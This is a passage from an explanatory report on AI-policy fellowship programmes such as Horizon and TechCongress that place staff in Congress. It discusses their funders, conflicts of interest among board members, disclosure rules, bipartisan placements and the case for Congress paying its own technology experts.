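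Congress may become more welcoming at the same time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027 and that members are already planning investigations of technology companies. One concerns how Nvidia's most advanced chips reached China, a subject some Horizon fellows have experience with. If agency placements fall and congressional ones rise, Horizon's total could stay the same.

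The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public about AI. Nolan and Forlini wrote that hostility to AI appeared to have grown since the campaign began, and cited a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The effective altruism movement has remained in public view. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said he saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up, and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York that October.

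Organisations have changed how they describe themselves, but those changes are hard to connect to the campaign. Open Philanthropy took its new name soon after Sacks's accusations but long before the attacks of 2026, and organisations usually spend months planning a new name. Horizon dropped its language about catastrophic risks at least two years earlier. Dario Amodei now distances himself from effective altruism, and Scribner notes that Amodei has never called himself an effective altruist.

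### Overlapping roles and disclosure

Some people hold several positions in this small field. Jason Matheny founded CSET, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND. In September 2023 he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. RAND told Politico that it had reviewed his role in the trust for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial stake. He also once sat on the advisory board of Horizon, whose fellows have worked at both RAND and CSET.

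80,000 Hours has announced a board that included an official from the UK AI Security Institute and a grantmaker from Open Philanthropy. The institute employs people whom 80,000 Hours has advised, and Open Philanthropy has provided most of its money. Neither fact shows misconduct, and a small charity benefits from board members who know its field. But a grantmaker who helps govern a charity will find it harder to judge its next application impartially. The usual remedy is to publish the connection and keep the grantmaker out of the funding decision.

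David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. He compared Horizon to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a seemingly independent foundation. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Horizon names its fellows on its website and Politico used their biographies. But Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and some of Horizon's later money has come through donor-advised funds that conceal individual donors.

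A useful disclosure rule would require each office to publish its fellow's name, previous employer and ultimate funders, along with the subjects the fellow works on. A journalist could then compare this information with the office's legislation. Donors who value privacy might stop giving, which would be a real loss for Horizon but a small one for the public.

Disclosure doesn't settle whether an arrangement is acceptable. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation openly described its two fellows as "presented by" Google and Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation compared this to logos on racing cars and called it almost certainly unethical, though probably legal.

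### Conservative and cross-party programmes

By November 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken fellows too. This is good evidence that Horizon doesn't serve one party. It doesn't address Raji's objection to the emphasis on catastrophe, because people in both parties can share that emphasis.

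The same limit applies to a bipartisan advisory board. It can make introductions and warn Horizon when its training sounds partisan. To address the objection about donors, the board would also need members who doubt the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the power to examine how Horizon selects fellows and its agreements with funders.

Horizon has also partnered with the Foundation for American Innovation, the right-of-centre think tank where Graves works, which may help it find Republican candidates and hosts. The foundation's own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship avoids part of the problem because it trains people who already work for Congress or the administration. In Congress, the member they work for chose them, pays them and can dismiss them. The fellowship's politics are also clear from its name.

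However, training can expose staffers to outside influence even if no outside group pays their salaries. The foundation co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. A staffer who learns about AI mainly from a company's presentation may adopt the company's view. In 2023, civil rights and consumer groups began to build their own network, starting with a briefing on Capitol Hill about the harms of existing AI systems. Raji thought they were badly outmatched in money and organisation. Staffers can get different views from competing networks only if donors fund more than one of them.

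### Public money for public experts

Many people who run or criticise these fellowships, including Zwetsloot and Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, agree that Congress should pay for its own experts. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office hosted one of the science association's fellows, said that more money for staff would reduce the need for fellows.

Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment is the most ambitious version of this idea. A cheaper version is to keep fellows who have already proved useful. Travis Moore of TechCongress told Bordelon in 2023 that two-thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could. If those proportions held for all 140 people TechCongress had placed by early 2026, nearly 50 wanted to stay but couldn't. Even at $150,000 a year each, the cost of a Horizon fellow, employing them all would cost about $7 million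 a year, compared with nearly $100 million for a new office.

Public salaries would make these experts answerable to the members who employ them and remove the worry about pleasing a donor to get the next post. But donors could still influence who applies. A publicly paid staffer may have chosen the work after reading an 80,000 Hours career review and talking to one of its advisers, both funded largely by Coefficient Giving.
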